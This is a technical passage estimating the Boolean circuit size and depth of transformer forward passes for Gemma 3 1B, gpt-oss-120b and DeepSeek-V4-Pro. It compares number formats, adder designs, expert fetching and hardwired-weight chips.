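|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit integer addition | 63 | 313 | 63 |
| 64-bit integer multiplication, 128-bit result | 8,128 | 19,904 | 127 |
| 64-bit float addition, from software | 5,385 | 8,190 | 235 |
| 64-bit float multiplication, from software | 19,626 | 21,947 | 129 |
| 64-bit float addition, from a chip library | 4,303 | – | 72 |
| 64-bit float multiplication, from a chip library | 11,068 | – | 111 |
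| 32-bit float addition, from a chip library | 1,820 | – | 59 |
| 32-bit float multiplication, from a chip library | 3,016 | – | 47 |

In the protocols that use these circuits, the parties have to exchange data for every AND gate but can compute an XOR on their own. XOR gates therefore add almost no overhead, and papers often report only the number of ANDs. That number greatly understates the total gate count of a Boolean circuit. The 64-bit adder, for example, has 376 gates, six times its number of ANDs.

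Designers also use more XORs when XORs are free. The integer multiplier has 8,128 AND gates (64² + 64 × 62 + 64), exactly what the formula above gives for one AND per full adder. Its XOR count fits five per full adder. That makes six gates per full adder where five are enough, so the whole multiplier has 28,032 gates instead of 24,064. Demmler and colleagues went further and set the area and delay of an XOR to zero in their software, so removing XORs did not reduce the area or delay it calculated.

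The floating-point circuits exceed the step-by-step count by more. For 64-bit numbers, the steps in the adder table add up to about 3,200 gates, while the Bristol adder has 13,575. Its makers compiled it from SoftFloat, a program that does floating-point arithmetic with ordinary processor instructions, rather than designing it to be small. Demmler and colleagues' adder has 20% fewer AND gates and less than a third of the AND depth.

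Demmler and colleagues give no XOR counts for their floating-point circuits. The Bristol circuits have about 1.5 XORs per AND in addition and 1.1 in multiplication. If the same ratios apply, Demmler and colleagues' 32-bit adder has about 4,600 gates, around three times the derived count, and their multiplier has about 6,400, around twice the derived count. They optimised for depth first and size second, so these figures are a reasonable upper end for a circuit that someone would build.

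### From transistors and chip area to gates

Chip designers more often publish transistor counts or areas than gate counts. A two-input NAND gate normally takes four transistors, so dividing a transistor count by four gives the equivalent number of NANDs. This overstates the number of gates if each of the 16 two-input gates counts as one, because most of the others take more than four transistors. The totals in *Implementation of a 8-bit Wallace Tree Multiplier* are consistent with six transistors for an AND or OR and eight for an XOR. The multiplier's 354 gates use 2,362 transistors, or 6.7 per gate, so dividing by 6.7 is a better conversion for arithmetic circuits.

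Converting a circuit's area to a gate count first requires multiplying the area by transistor density. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical density of 138 million transistors per square millimetre for high-density 5-nanometre chips. *Ten-Four* (2025) lists a 5-nanometre FP8 unit with an area of 0.000674 mm², which would hold about 93,000 transistors at that density. The unit's speed implies four multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, so each uses about 23,000 transistors, or 3,500 gates.

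This is probably too high, because part of the area isn't arithmetic. In *MAC units for a 2x2 int8 systolic array on Tiny Tapeout* (2026), the designer replaced the arithmetic of a small chip with a stub and found that the arithmetic had taken up only about 45% of the synthesised area, with storage, test logic and control taking up the rest. *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (2026) notes that storage, wiring and control usually take up most of the area of a processing element. If arithmetic also made up 45% of the FP8 unit's area, the unit would have about 1,600 arithmetic gates per multiply-accumulate. That is close to the 1,500 derived above, although the share could easily be different in a fast 5-nanometre design.

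### Adding many products at once

A projection adds up hundreds or thousands of products, but doesn't need a complete FP32 addition for each one. A circuit can find the largest exponent among 32 products, align all of them to it, add them as integers, and then normalise and round only once. *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu et al., 2025) assumes a unit of this kind in its hardware estimates. Each product has its own aligner, up to 24 bits wide, while all 32 share one normaliser and one FP32 adder. By the gate counts above, each product then needs about 600 gates for addition instead of 1,400.

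The result can differ from a one-by-one sum in the last digits, which is acceptable under Sheffield and colleagues' looser standard. A bit-exact copy has to match the model's own hardware. If that hardware does one FP32 addition per product, a BF16 multiply-accumulate takes about 1,850 gates.

Block-scaled 4-bit formats reduce the gate count much further. In MXFP4, 32 numbers share one scale factor, which is a power of two. Doubling the possible FP4 values gives the integers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, ignoring sign. A product of two of them is at most 144, and the sum of 32 products is at most 4,608, which fits in 13 bits plus a sign. Short integer adders can therefore sum the block exactly, using about 50 gates per product. Adding the block to the running sum takes one FP32 addition, two 8-bit additions for the scale factors and a conversion to floating point. Together these use about 1,600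 gates, or another 50 per product. The multiplier, including the logic that positions its result, has about 40 gates if we convert a transistor count that Liu and colleagues imply. The total is roughly 150 gates per product, a tenth of what a separate FP32 addition for every product would require.

The estimate of 150 gates may be too low. In Chen and colleagues' model, a unit for NVFP4, another 4-bit format, has 54% of the area of an MXFP8 unit, which would be closer to 400 gates. NVFP4 has blocks of 16, so fewer products share the FP32 adder. Applying its scale factors also takes multiplications instead of additions.

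The figure of 150 gates also applies only if both factors are in FP4. When the data is in FP8, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the products cover a wider range of exponents and need a full aligner, so the gate count is close to that of FP8. An FP4 weight times a BF16 number takes about 650 gates. Storing the weights in 4 bits shrinks the multiplier, which was already the smaller part of the circuit.

Integer arithmetic needs no alignment or normalisation. The INT8 unit has about 450 gates, 320 for the multiplier and 132 for the 27-bit addition. *Implementation of a 8-bit Wallace Tree Multiplier* describes a complete unit with 439 gates and a 17-bit sum. Integer addition is also exact as long as the sum doesn't overflow, so a bit-exact circuit can do the additions in any order.

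The same method works for floating-point numbers if the integer is wide enough to hold every possible product. van Baalen and colleagues found that this method needed the fewest gates for FP8 with up to three exponent bits, and that it nearly matched floating-point addition at four. BF16 has eight exponent bits, so its products span roughly 500 binary places, and the addition alone would take about 2,500 gates.

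### Multiplying by a constant weight

When the weights are constants, most of the multiplier's gates are unnecessary. Ignoring the sign, of the eight FP4 values, only 1.5, 3 and 6 need any gates. Each is 3 times a power of two, and 3x is x + 2x, which takes a single addition.

Liu and colleagues, who designed a chip with the weights of gpt-oss-120b built into its wiring, put the average FP4 constant multiplier at 42.5 transistors, about a sixth of a general FP4 multiplier. That is equivalent to 11 NAND gates, or six gates of mixed types. A constant multiplier together with its addition, which uses short integers and no FP32, takes 200 transistors or more, so addition accounts for nearly four-fifths of the unit.

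Their design then avoids nearly all the multiplications. Each output of a layer in gpt-oss-120b is a sum of 2,880 products, but a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. The chip adds up all the inputs that share a weight value, then multiplies each of the 16 sums once. A Boolean circuit can do the same, but it still has to add up 2,880 inputs. The chip needs few transistors for these additions because it feeds in the numbers one bit at a time and reuses the same gates for each bit. A circuit without loops would need a new copy of the gates for every bit, so the chip's transistor count is not an upper limit on the circuit's gate count.

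For longer formats, the number of additions depends on the digits of the weight. Multiplying x by 1111 in binary takes three additions, or one subtraction if 15x is computed as 16x − x. With subtractions allowed, about one digit in three is nonzero on average. A BF16 weight has eight digits, so it takes about two additions, or 90 gates, compared with 320 for the general multiplier. In FP8 the reduction is only about 40 gates.

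Hardwiring the weights cuts the gate count of a multiply-accumulate by only about 30% in BF16 and less than 10% in FP8, because the aligner and adder do not shrink.

### Exponentials, division and square roots

Demmler and colleagues' 32-bit circuits use 9,740 AND gates for a base-2 exponential, 5,395 for a division and 2,455 for a square root. These counts leave out XORs, but ratios between counts from the same collection are still informative. By this measure, an exponential takes as many gates as two FP32 multiply-accumulates, or about five multiply-accumulates with BF16 factors and an FP32 sum.

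Softmax needs so few exponentials that they add only about 4% to the gates for attention in gpt-oss-120b and about 1% in Gemma 3 1B. If we use grouped additions, which take fewer gates, and an unoptimized exponential circuit, the exponentials make up around 15% of the gates for attention in gpt-oss-120b. That is still less than 1% of the gates for the forward pass at a context of 1,000 tokens, where attention is a small part of the work.

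Division, square roots and GeLU add less to the total gate count because they are used less often than multiply-accumulates. Softmax can divide once per output number instead of once per score, and a normalisation step needs one square root for a whole vector. Gemma's feed-forward block has one GeLU for every 3,456 multiply-accumulates.

### Gates per multiply-accumulate

The low figures in the table below assume that the circuit adds products in groups of 32 and does one FP32 addition per group. The constant-weight column assumes the same design with hardwired weights, so it applies to the projections but not to the attention scores or the weighted sum of values. The high figures assume a separate FP32 addition for every product, in the depth-optimised style of Demmler and colleagues, and multipliers that are larger than the formula gives by the same ratio as theirs. The INT8 row uses integer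 addition throughout, with the Kogge-Stone adder for the high figures. The FP4 row assumes that both factors are in FP4. All figures are rounded.

| Format of the factors | Low | Low, constant weight | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 11,000 |
| FP16 | 1,300 | 800 | 6,000 |
| BF16 | 1,000 | 700 | 5,400 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 700 | 650 | 4,800 |
| FP4, block-scaled | 150 | 100 | 4,700 |
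| INT8 | 450 | 200 | 1,000 |

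## The total gate count of a forward pass

Gemma 3 1B is the easiest of the three models to convert, because it uses all its weights on every token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the low estimate has two parts:

- The projections multiply 698 million weights at each of the 1,000 positions, which makes 7.0 × 10¹¹ multiply-accumulates. At 700 gates each, the low figure for BF16 with constant weights, they need 4.9 × 10¹⁴ gates.
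- In attention, an average position has about 500 tokens in view in each of the four dense layers and 381 in each of the 22 windowed ones. Each token in view takes 2,048 multiply-accumulates per layer, so the whole prompt takes 2.1 × 10¹⁰. Both factors depend on the prompt, which raises the figure to 1,000 gates each and gives 2.1 × 10¹³ gates.

The total is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ gates. The high estimate, which assumes 5,400 gates per multiply-accumulate, is 3.9 × 10¹⁵. At the maximum context of 32,768 tokens, the low estimate is 1.6 × 10¹⁶ gates for the weight products and 5.2 × 10¹⁵ for the attention products, so attention's share rises from 4% to about a quarter.

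### Work that FLOPs leave out

Some steps, such as the embedding lookup, need gates even though they involve no arithmetic. To look up a row, the circuit first decodes the 18-bit token number into 262,144 wires, exactly one of which carries a 1. Each of the row's 18,432 bits is then the OR of the wires for all the rows that have a 1 in that position. About half the rows do, so each bit takes around 131,000 gates and the whole lookup takes 2.4 × 10⁹, or 0.5% of the gates needed for one token's weight products.

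Unusual operations add even less to the gate count. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the residual addition with four parallel copies of the vector and a 4-by-4 matrix that mixes them. The model computes a new matrix for each token and normalises its rows and columns 20 times, which takes 640 divisions. At roughly 12,000 gates each, these divisions take about 8 million gates, compared with about 500 billion for the layer's weight products.

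The expensive omission is choice, because a circuit has to be ready for any experts the router might pick.

### Unused experts

gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts in each layer and uses four of them for each token. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 114.71 billion of its 116.83 billion parameters are in these feed-forward blocks. One way to convert the model is to build all the experts with constant weights, run them all on every token and discard 124 results. An FP4 constant times a BF16 number takes about 600 gates, including the addition, so the experts need 6.9 × 10¹³ gates per token.

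The alternative is to build four general-purpose expert circuits per layer and feed them the weights of the experts the router selects. The network that fetches these weights works like the embedding lookup. It decodes the number of the chosen expert into 128 wires, and each bit of each weight is the OR of about half of them. At 4.25 bits per weight, this takes around 270 gates per weight.

We can shrink this network a lot, because millions of weight bits depend on the same 128 wires. We divide the wires into eight groups of 16. The circuit can compute the OR of each group's 65,536 subsets in advance, using half a million gates for all eight groups. Each weight bit is then the OR of one result from each group, which takes seven gates, so fetching a whole weight now takes about 30 gates.

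The weight is no longer a constant in the multiplier, so each multiply-accumulate takes 650 gates plus the 30 for fetching. Each token uses 3.6 billion expert weights, so the experts take 2.4 × 10¹² gates, less than 1/28 of the number needed to run all of them.

| Gates for the experts, per token, low estimate | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Selectable expert weights, total | 1.15 × 10¹¹ | 1.55 × 10¹² |
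| Selectable expert weights, used for one token | 3.6 × 10⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Running every expert | 6.9 × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Fetching the chosen weights | 2.4 × 10¹² | 1.9 × 10¹³ |

In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fetching takes about 100 gates per weight because there are 384 experts to choose from. The first three layers have no router and pick experts using a fixed function of the token number. The circuit must still fetch those experts' weights, because the token number is one of its inputs.

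For a long context, even the simple network with 270 gates per weight is practical, because tokens that use the same expert can share one fetch. With 100,000 tokens, each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 400,000 pairs of a token and an expert. A sorting network sorts these pairs by expert, and the circuit cuts the sorted list into blocks of 100, starting a new block whenever the expert changes, which gives at most 4,128 blocks. The circuit fetches one expert's weights for each block and uses them 100 times, so fetching adds under 3 gates per multiply-accumulate. Partly filled blocks add about 3% to the work. Sorting the vectors and returning them to their places adds less than 1%.

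Sorting the tokens and sending them to experts with constant weights would not work as well. All 100,000 tokens might choose the same four experts, so every expert would need 100,000 copies. Training usually spreads tokens fairly evenly, but a circuit that relied on this would give wrong results for some prompts.

### Sparse attention and large tables

The indexer in DeepSeek-V4-Pro raises the same problem with keys and values instead of weights. At the end of a million-token context, it picks 1,024 of 250,000 compressed entries. The circuit could attend to all the entries and set the attention weights of the unchosen ones to zero. In the 30 indexed layers, this would take 4.9 × 10¹⁷ multiply-accumulates over the whole context, or 3.4 × 10²⁰ gates.

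Here too, fetching takes far fewer gates, although the circuit can't use ready-made subsets because the entries aren't constants. The circuit marks the chosen entries and moves them to the front of the list in up to 18 stages, in which an entry either stays or moves forward by 1, 2, 4, 8 places and so on. Each stage takes three gates per bit. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, 64 of an entry's 512 numbers are in BF16 and the others in FP8, so each entry has 4,608 bits. An average position has 125,000 entries to choose from and needs about 3 × 10¹⁰ gates per layer to collect them. Over the million positions and 30 layers, the total is 9 × 10¹⁷ gates.

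The indexer needs about five times as many gates. Its 64 small heads work in FP4 and use 3.1 × 10¹⁶ multiply-accumulates and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ gates over the context. Contexts of up to 4,096 tokens need neither the indexer nor the fetching, because they produce at most 1,024 entries and the model uses them all.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* would need fewer gates for these fetches, because several of its layers share the same long-range keys and values and reuse the same selection, so one fetch can serve all of them. But it also has 196 billion "Engram" parameters, stored in tables that the model looks up rather than multiplies by. If each parameter takes 8 bits, a circuit that reads the tables once per token, in the same way as the embedding, needs about 8 × 10¹¹ gates. That is around 14% of what the 8 billion active weights need when the model reads a prompt. In a long context, sorting the requests by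 row would again let many tokens share one pass through the tables.

### Gate budgets for the three models

The next table combines these counts. The low estimates assume that the mixture-of-experts models fetch their weights. In gpt-oss-120b, each multiply-accumulate takes 680 gates for expert weights and 700 for other weights. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* page lists FP8 as the format for most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights outside the experts, so each multiply-accumulate takes 650 gates for those weights and 800 for the selectable experts' weights. The attention column includes the gates for the indexer and for fetching its entries. The high estimates use the figures for separate, depth-optimised additions.

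| Model and input | Weight products, low | Attention products, low | Total, low | Total, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, one new token | 7.0 × 10¹¹ | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10¹² | 7.0 × 10¹² |
| Gemma 3 1B, 1,000 tokens | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Gemma 3 1B, 32,768 tokens (its limit) | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| gpt-oss-120b, one new token | 3.5 × 10¹² | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
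| gpt-oss-120b, 1,000 tokens | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 9.1 × 10¹³ | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100,000 tokens | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 7.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one new token | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3.7 × 10¹³ | 7.2 × 10¹³ | 7.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1,000 tokens | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 100,000 tokens | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ |
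| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1 million tokens | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 4.8 × 10²⁰ |

The rows for one new token assume the maximum context, with the keys and values of all earlier tokens supplied as inputs. The table leaves out exponentials, which add at most about 15% to the attention products in gpt-oss-120b.

The low and high totals differ by a factor of six to ten, almost entirely because of adder design. For a closed frontier model with 100 billion to 1 trillion active parameters, the same method gives between 7 × 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁸ gates for 1,000 tokens. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the model's size.

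### Chips with the model built in

Liu and colleagues estimated that wiring gpt-oss-120b directly into silicon, with separate gates for every weight, would take at least 176,000 mm² of chip. At their density of 138 million transistors per mm², that is 2.4 × 10¹³ transistors, equivalent to 6 × 10¹² NAND gates or 3.6 × 10¹² gates of mixed types. This design corresponds to the circuit that runs every expert on one token, without the attention products, so we can compare their gate counts.

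By the method above, that circuit has 7 × 10¹³ gates, about 20 times as many. Most of the gap comes from the data format. Liu and colleagues assumed a unit that multiplies a 4-bit weight by a 4-bit input and adds up the results with short integer adders, while the count above assumes 16-bit data and aligns every product before adding. With the earlier figure of 100 gates for an FP4 constant times an FP4 number, the count falls to 1.2 × 10¹³, about three times theirs. This is reasonable agreement, given that their figure is an ideal estimate and their sums never use floating point.

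The area depends on the total number of parameters, because each weight has its own gates even when the current token doesn't use it. Using only four of 128 experts per token saves power but no area. A chip reuses the same gates for each token, so one copy of the experts serves every token it processes. A circuit for a 1,000-token prompt would need 1,000 copies of all the experts, so fetching is better for a circuit, even though the chip designers hardwired everything.

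Liu and colleagues' final design has a total area of only 13,232 mm² across 16 chips. The weight arrays take up 573 mm² of each chip. At the same density, they have about 11 transistors per weight, fewer than a full adder has. The arrays can be this small partly because they reuse the same gates for each bit of the input. A circuit can't do this, so the design's area is a poor measure of circuit size.

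Taalas, a Canadian startup, has built a chip of this type, the HC1, which it announced in February 2026 with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wired into it. According to company figures reported in heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the chip has about 53 billion transistors, measures 815 mm² and is made with a 6-nanometre process. Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, claims 17,000 tokens per second for each user, as measured by the company. AMD has since bought Taalas for up to $2.9 billion, according to the Russian news report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

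The HC1 has fewer than seven transistors per weight, enough for about one gate. Even with 8-bit integers and constant weights, a circuit for one token would need around 1.6 × 10¹² gates, about 200 times as many as the chip could hold. The chip must therefore reuse its gates many times for each token. It has time to do so because, at 17,000 tokens per second, each token takes 59 microseconds, or tens of thousands of clock cycles at a typical 1 gigahertz.

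The HC1 also computes a slightly different function from the original model. Bajic writes that the weights have 3 or 6 bits and that this lowers the quality of the answers somewhat. A gate count derived from the chip would apply to that modified model.

Taalas also says it can run DeepSeek R1 on 30 chips, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. R1 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. At the HC1's 8 billion weights per chip, the active weights would fit on five chips and the full set would need 84. Thirty chips is far more than the active weights require, but it is enough for the full set only if each chip holds far more weights than the HC1.

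### How much smaller the circuit could be

All these totals come from converting the model operation by operation, and the smallest circuit for the same function may need far fewer gates. The clearest savings come from treating the weights as constants. Grouping inputs by weight value, as Liu and colleagues do, removes nearly all the multiplications but not the additions, which need most of the gates.

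A circuit can also share additions between outputs. Two of the projections in each gpt-oss-120b expert take the same 2,880 inputs and together produce 5,760 outputs. An FP4 weight has 15 possible values, so two neighbouring inputs can enter an output in only 225 combinations. Apart from zero, half of these are the negatives of the other half, so the circuit computes only 112 combinations for each of the 1,440 pairs of inputs. Each output then adds up 1,440 of these results instead of 2,880 products. Including the preparation, this takes 51% as many additions as the original method. Groups of three inputs reduce this to 43%, but with groups of four, preparing the combinations would take more additions than the entire original method.

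This saving requires constant weights, so a circuit that fetches its experts can't use it. If all 128 experts had constant weights, they could share precomputed sums, and groups of four would cut the additions to about a quarter. The circuit would still need around eight times as many additions as one that fetches the chosen experts.

Pruning a model means setting its least important weights to zero. If the weights are constants in the circuit, a zero weight needs neither a multiplier nor an adder, so pruning half the weights of Gemma 3 1B would remove about half the gates for its weight products. The pruned model counts as the same function only if its outputs don't materially change, which needs testing. Pruning saves less in a mixture-of-experts model because the experts share a circuit that receives the fetched weights. That circuit needs a multiplier wherever any expert has a nonzero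 weight, and different experts have zeros in different places.

Fast matrix multiplication can reduce the work when many tokens go through the same projection. Strassen's method, published in 1969, multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Because the entries can be matrices, a circuit can apply the method repeatedly, and five rounds leave 51% of the multiplications. The method adds and subtracts blocks of the matrices before multiplying them. These extra operations and the longer numbers they produce offset some of the saving, and the rounding changes, so the circuit can't reproduce the original forward pass bit for bit.

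A model computes many attention heads on the same tokens, so it might also save work by computing them together. Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, give examples where combining tasks reduces the work. Multiplying an n-by-n matrix by n vectors takes about n³ operations one vector at a time, but about n^2.372 if the best known method handles them all at once. Computing the sum of n matrix products also takes fewer operations than computing each product individually.

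They then prove that attention heads offer no comparable saving. Their results cover a transformer with L layers, H heads per layer and N tokens, in two cases:

- If the vectors are short compared with N, any method needs about LHN² steps, the same as computing each head separately. The proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that no method for checking whether a logical formula can be satisfied is much faster than trying every assignment.
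- If the vectors have about as many entries as there are tokens, any circuit needs about LHN^ω arithmetic gates, where ω is the exponent of the fastest possible matrix multiplication. This result needs no conjecture, but it does require ω to be greater than 2. The best known methods give 2.372.

To prove the first result, Saha and colleagues start with three sets of vectors of zeros and ones and ask whether it is possible to pick one vector from each set so that no position has a 1 in all three. They put two of the sets into the prompt and the third into the weights, with one vector for each head. The combined output of the heads then shows whether such a triple exists, so a much faster way of computing the heads would also solve this problem quickly, which researchers believe is impossible.

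These results leave room for smaller circuits. They hide factors that grow more slowly than any power of N, so they are compatible with a circuit that has a tenth of the gates at any realistic length. The first result is about running time, and the second is about circuits whose gates add, multiply or take exponentials of real numbers, so neither counts Boolean gates. The proof of the first also treats the weights as part of the problem, while a circuit for one trained model only has to handle that model's weights. No one has shown that those weights are as hard as the ones in the proof.

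A counting argument gives a rough minimum gate count for circuits with hardwired weights. The published file of gpt-oss-120b is 60.8 GiB, or 5.2 × 10¹¹ bits. Describing a circuit with several billion gates takes about 70 bits per gate: four for its type and 33 for each of its two inputs. Circuits with fewer than about 7 billion gates therefore have shorter descriptions than the weight file, so there are too few of them to match every possible weight file. If different weights give different functions, most weight settings need at least about 7 billion gates, whatever the context length.

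The low estimate for 1,000 tokens is over 400,000 times that minimum. Trained weights are far from random, so gpt-oss-120b could need fewer gates than the minimum. Proving such a minimum for one particular model is far out of reach. The strongest bound that Kulikov and colleagues could cite is 3.01 gates per input bit, which would come to about 54,000 gates for a 1,000-token prompt to Gemma 3 1B. No one has proved even that much for a language model.

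## The circuit depth of a forward pass

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, but a circuit for its forward pass has thousands of levels of gates, because each layer computes several long sums one after another. A two-input gate can add only two numbers, so a sum of k terms needs a tree of gates. The first level adds the terms in pairs, and each later level adds the previous level's results in pairs, until one number is left after ⌈log₂ k⌉ levels (the brackets mean rounding up). Two-input gates can't compute the sum in fewer levels, because the output of a circuit with d levels depends on at most 2ᵈ inputs.

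In one of Gemma's 22 windowed layers, the longest path goes through six sums, with 1,152, 256, 512, 1,024, 1,152 and 6,912 terms. Their addition trees have 11 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 13 = 62 levels. In the four dense layers at full context, the third sum has 32,768 terms and needs 15 levels instead of 9. The model's 26 layers therefore have 1,636 levels of addition, not counting multiplications, exponentials or normalisation. The total depth depends on what a single gate can do.

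### Gates on real numbers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, using gates that add, multiply or transform real numbers. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, work through the code of each Gemma 3 model, and then checked its calculations themselves. They also wrote a tool that reads a model's program and adds up the depth of each operation.

| Model | Depth at context length T | At maximum context, by hand | At maximum context, by the tool |
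|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The 8 in the first formula comes from two sums over the whole context in each of the four dense layers, one in softmax and one over the values. The tool takes seconds, while a careful hand calculation can take hours, but the tool's results are 27 to 29% higher because it misses shortcuts. For example, it may use a separate level of addition for an extra term that would fit into an existing tree.

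All of these figures are upper bounds, and the hand calculation could also be improved. It gives a windowed layer 169 levels, 82 of them for normalisation. Normalising 1,152 numbers takes 17 levels: 11 to sum the squares and six for single steps such as the square root. Each layer does this four times, and normalising the queries and keys takes another 14 levels.

### 32-bit gates

Sheffield and colleagues got the depth down to 1,954, using gates that compute any function of two 32-bit values. They used three shortcuts:

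- **Packing.** Gemma's vectors are in BF16, so two numbers fit on one 32-bit wire. The first level of a sum can then combine four numbers per gate instead of two, which saves one level.
- **Fusing.** A single gate can multiply its inputs by constant weights, add the results and apply a function such as GeLU, because all of this is still one function of two values.
- **Parallel normalisation.** Dividing a vector after the projection gives the same result as dividing it before, so the circuit can compute the divisor while the projection is running.

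With these shortcuts, a windowed layer has 73 levels.

| Step | Levels |
|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | 10 |
| Attention scores | 9 |
| Postponed divisions and exponential | 2 |
| Weighted sum of values | 10 |
| Division for softmax | 1 |
| Output projection | 10 |
| Normalisation and residual addition | 3 |
| Feed-forward, up | 10 |
| Postponed division, GeLU and gating | 2 |
| Feed-forward, down | 13 |
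| Normalisation and residual addition | 3 |
| Total | 73 |

The attention scores need eight levels for their 256 terms and another for the products, because both factors depend on the prompt. The output projection starts from 32-bit numbers. It needs one level to pack them in pairs and nine more for its 1,024 terms.

A dense layer has 79 levels at full context because its sum over the values needs six more levels. After the last layer, the circuit needs one level for the final normalisation, 10 for the projection onto the vocabulary and 21 to find the highest of 262,144 scores. The total is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954 levels.

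For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and context length S, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate depth of

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, only 1% above their detailed count. The match is partly luck, because the formula's errors nearly cancel. The formula assumes every layer is dense, which adds 132 levels, but it also leaves out the 32 levels at the end and underestimates the layers themselves by 78.

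A more general version of the formula has separate terms for the head size h and the feed-forward width m:

L × (3⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 8)

This gives 71 levels for a windowed layer, where the window length replaces S, and 77 for a dense one. Both are two levels below the detailed count, probably because Gemma has more normalisation steps than a standard transformer.

Most of the difference between 4,490 and 1,954 comes from parallel normalisation, which doesn't need 32-bit gates. Using it with real-number gates would lower the first figure to roughly 2,200, bringing the two papers' totals for Gemma much closer together.

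A depth in 32-bit gates can be misleading for other computations, because one gate can do far more than an addition. For instance, it could take the two halves of a 64-bit number and return the number's smallest prime factor. As noted earlier, almost all functions of 64 bits need an extremely large Boolean circuit. The 1,954 levels are meaningful for Gemma because its gates only add, multiply, compare and apply a few smooth functions, all of which have small circuits.

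### Two-input Boolean gates

To get a depth in Boolean gates, we have to replace each arithmetic operation with its own circuit. That depth depends mostly on how often the circuit rounds.

Suppose it rounds after every addition, as FP32 hardware does. A shallow FP32 adder has about 60 levels:

- about 10 to compare the two numbers and subtract their exponents
- 10 to align them, since each of the five shifting stages takes two levels
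- 12 to add the significands
- about 18 to find the leading 1 and shift it to the front
- about 10 to round

The adder by Demmler and colleagues has 59 AND gates on its longest path, and its XOR gates would add more levels. An adder tree that sums 1,152 terms has 11 levels of these adders, or 660 levels of gates. The six sums in a windowed layer take 3,720 levels, and multiplications, exponentials and divisions bring the layer to roughly 5,000. The whole model then has about 130,000 levels.

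A much shallower design avoids both rounding and carrying until the end of each sum. It uses fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale, so there are no exponents to align. It also uses carry-save addition. A carry-save adder puts three numbers into a row of full adders, one per column, and doesn't pass the carries along. Instead it collects the sum digits into one number and the carries into another. Adding 5, 3 and 6 works like this:

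```
  101   (5)
  011   (3)
  110   (6)
 ----
  000   sum digits (0)
 111    carries, one place to the left (14)
```

To add a list of numbers, the circuit splits it into groups of three and replaces each group with two numbers that have the same total. This takes three levels of gates, regardless of the numbers' width. Each round shortens the list by a third. When two numbers remain, a single tree-shaped adder adds them.

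In the projections, each BF16 weight has about three nonzero digits if subtractions are allowed, so each product is about three shifted copies of the input, added or subtracted. The 1,152 products therefore become about 3,456 numbers to sum. Carry-save addition reduces these to two numbers in 19 stages, or 57 levels, and the final addition takes about 14 more levels. The attention products multiply two 16-bit numbers that depend on the prompt, so each contributes 16 numbers to the sum.

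| Sum in a windowed layer | Terms | Levels, rounding after every addition | Levels, carry-save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | 1,152 | 660 | 71 |
| Attention scores | 256 | 480 | 75 |
| Weighted sum of values | 512 | 540 | 81 |
| Output projection | 1,024 | 600 | 71 |
| Feed-forward, up | 1,152 | 660 | 71 |
| Feed-forward, down | 6,912 | 780 | 86 |
| Total | | 3,720 | 455 |

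The carry-save column includes the multiplications. The circuit can use lookup tables for exponentials, GeLU and reciprocals. Any function of 16 bits has a circuit of at most 19 levels, with four to recognise each possible input and 15 to combine the inputs for which an output bit is 1. With lookup tables and the postponed divisions, a layer has around 735 levels and the model about 20,000.

This low-depth circuit also has a low gate count. Multiplying by a constant weight takes about 240 gates, because it adds three copies of a 16-bit number at five gates per bit. Including the lookup tables, a 1,000-token prompt needs around 3 × 10¹⁴ gates, less than the earlier low estimate of 5.1 × 10¹⁴.

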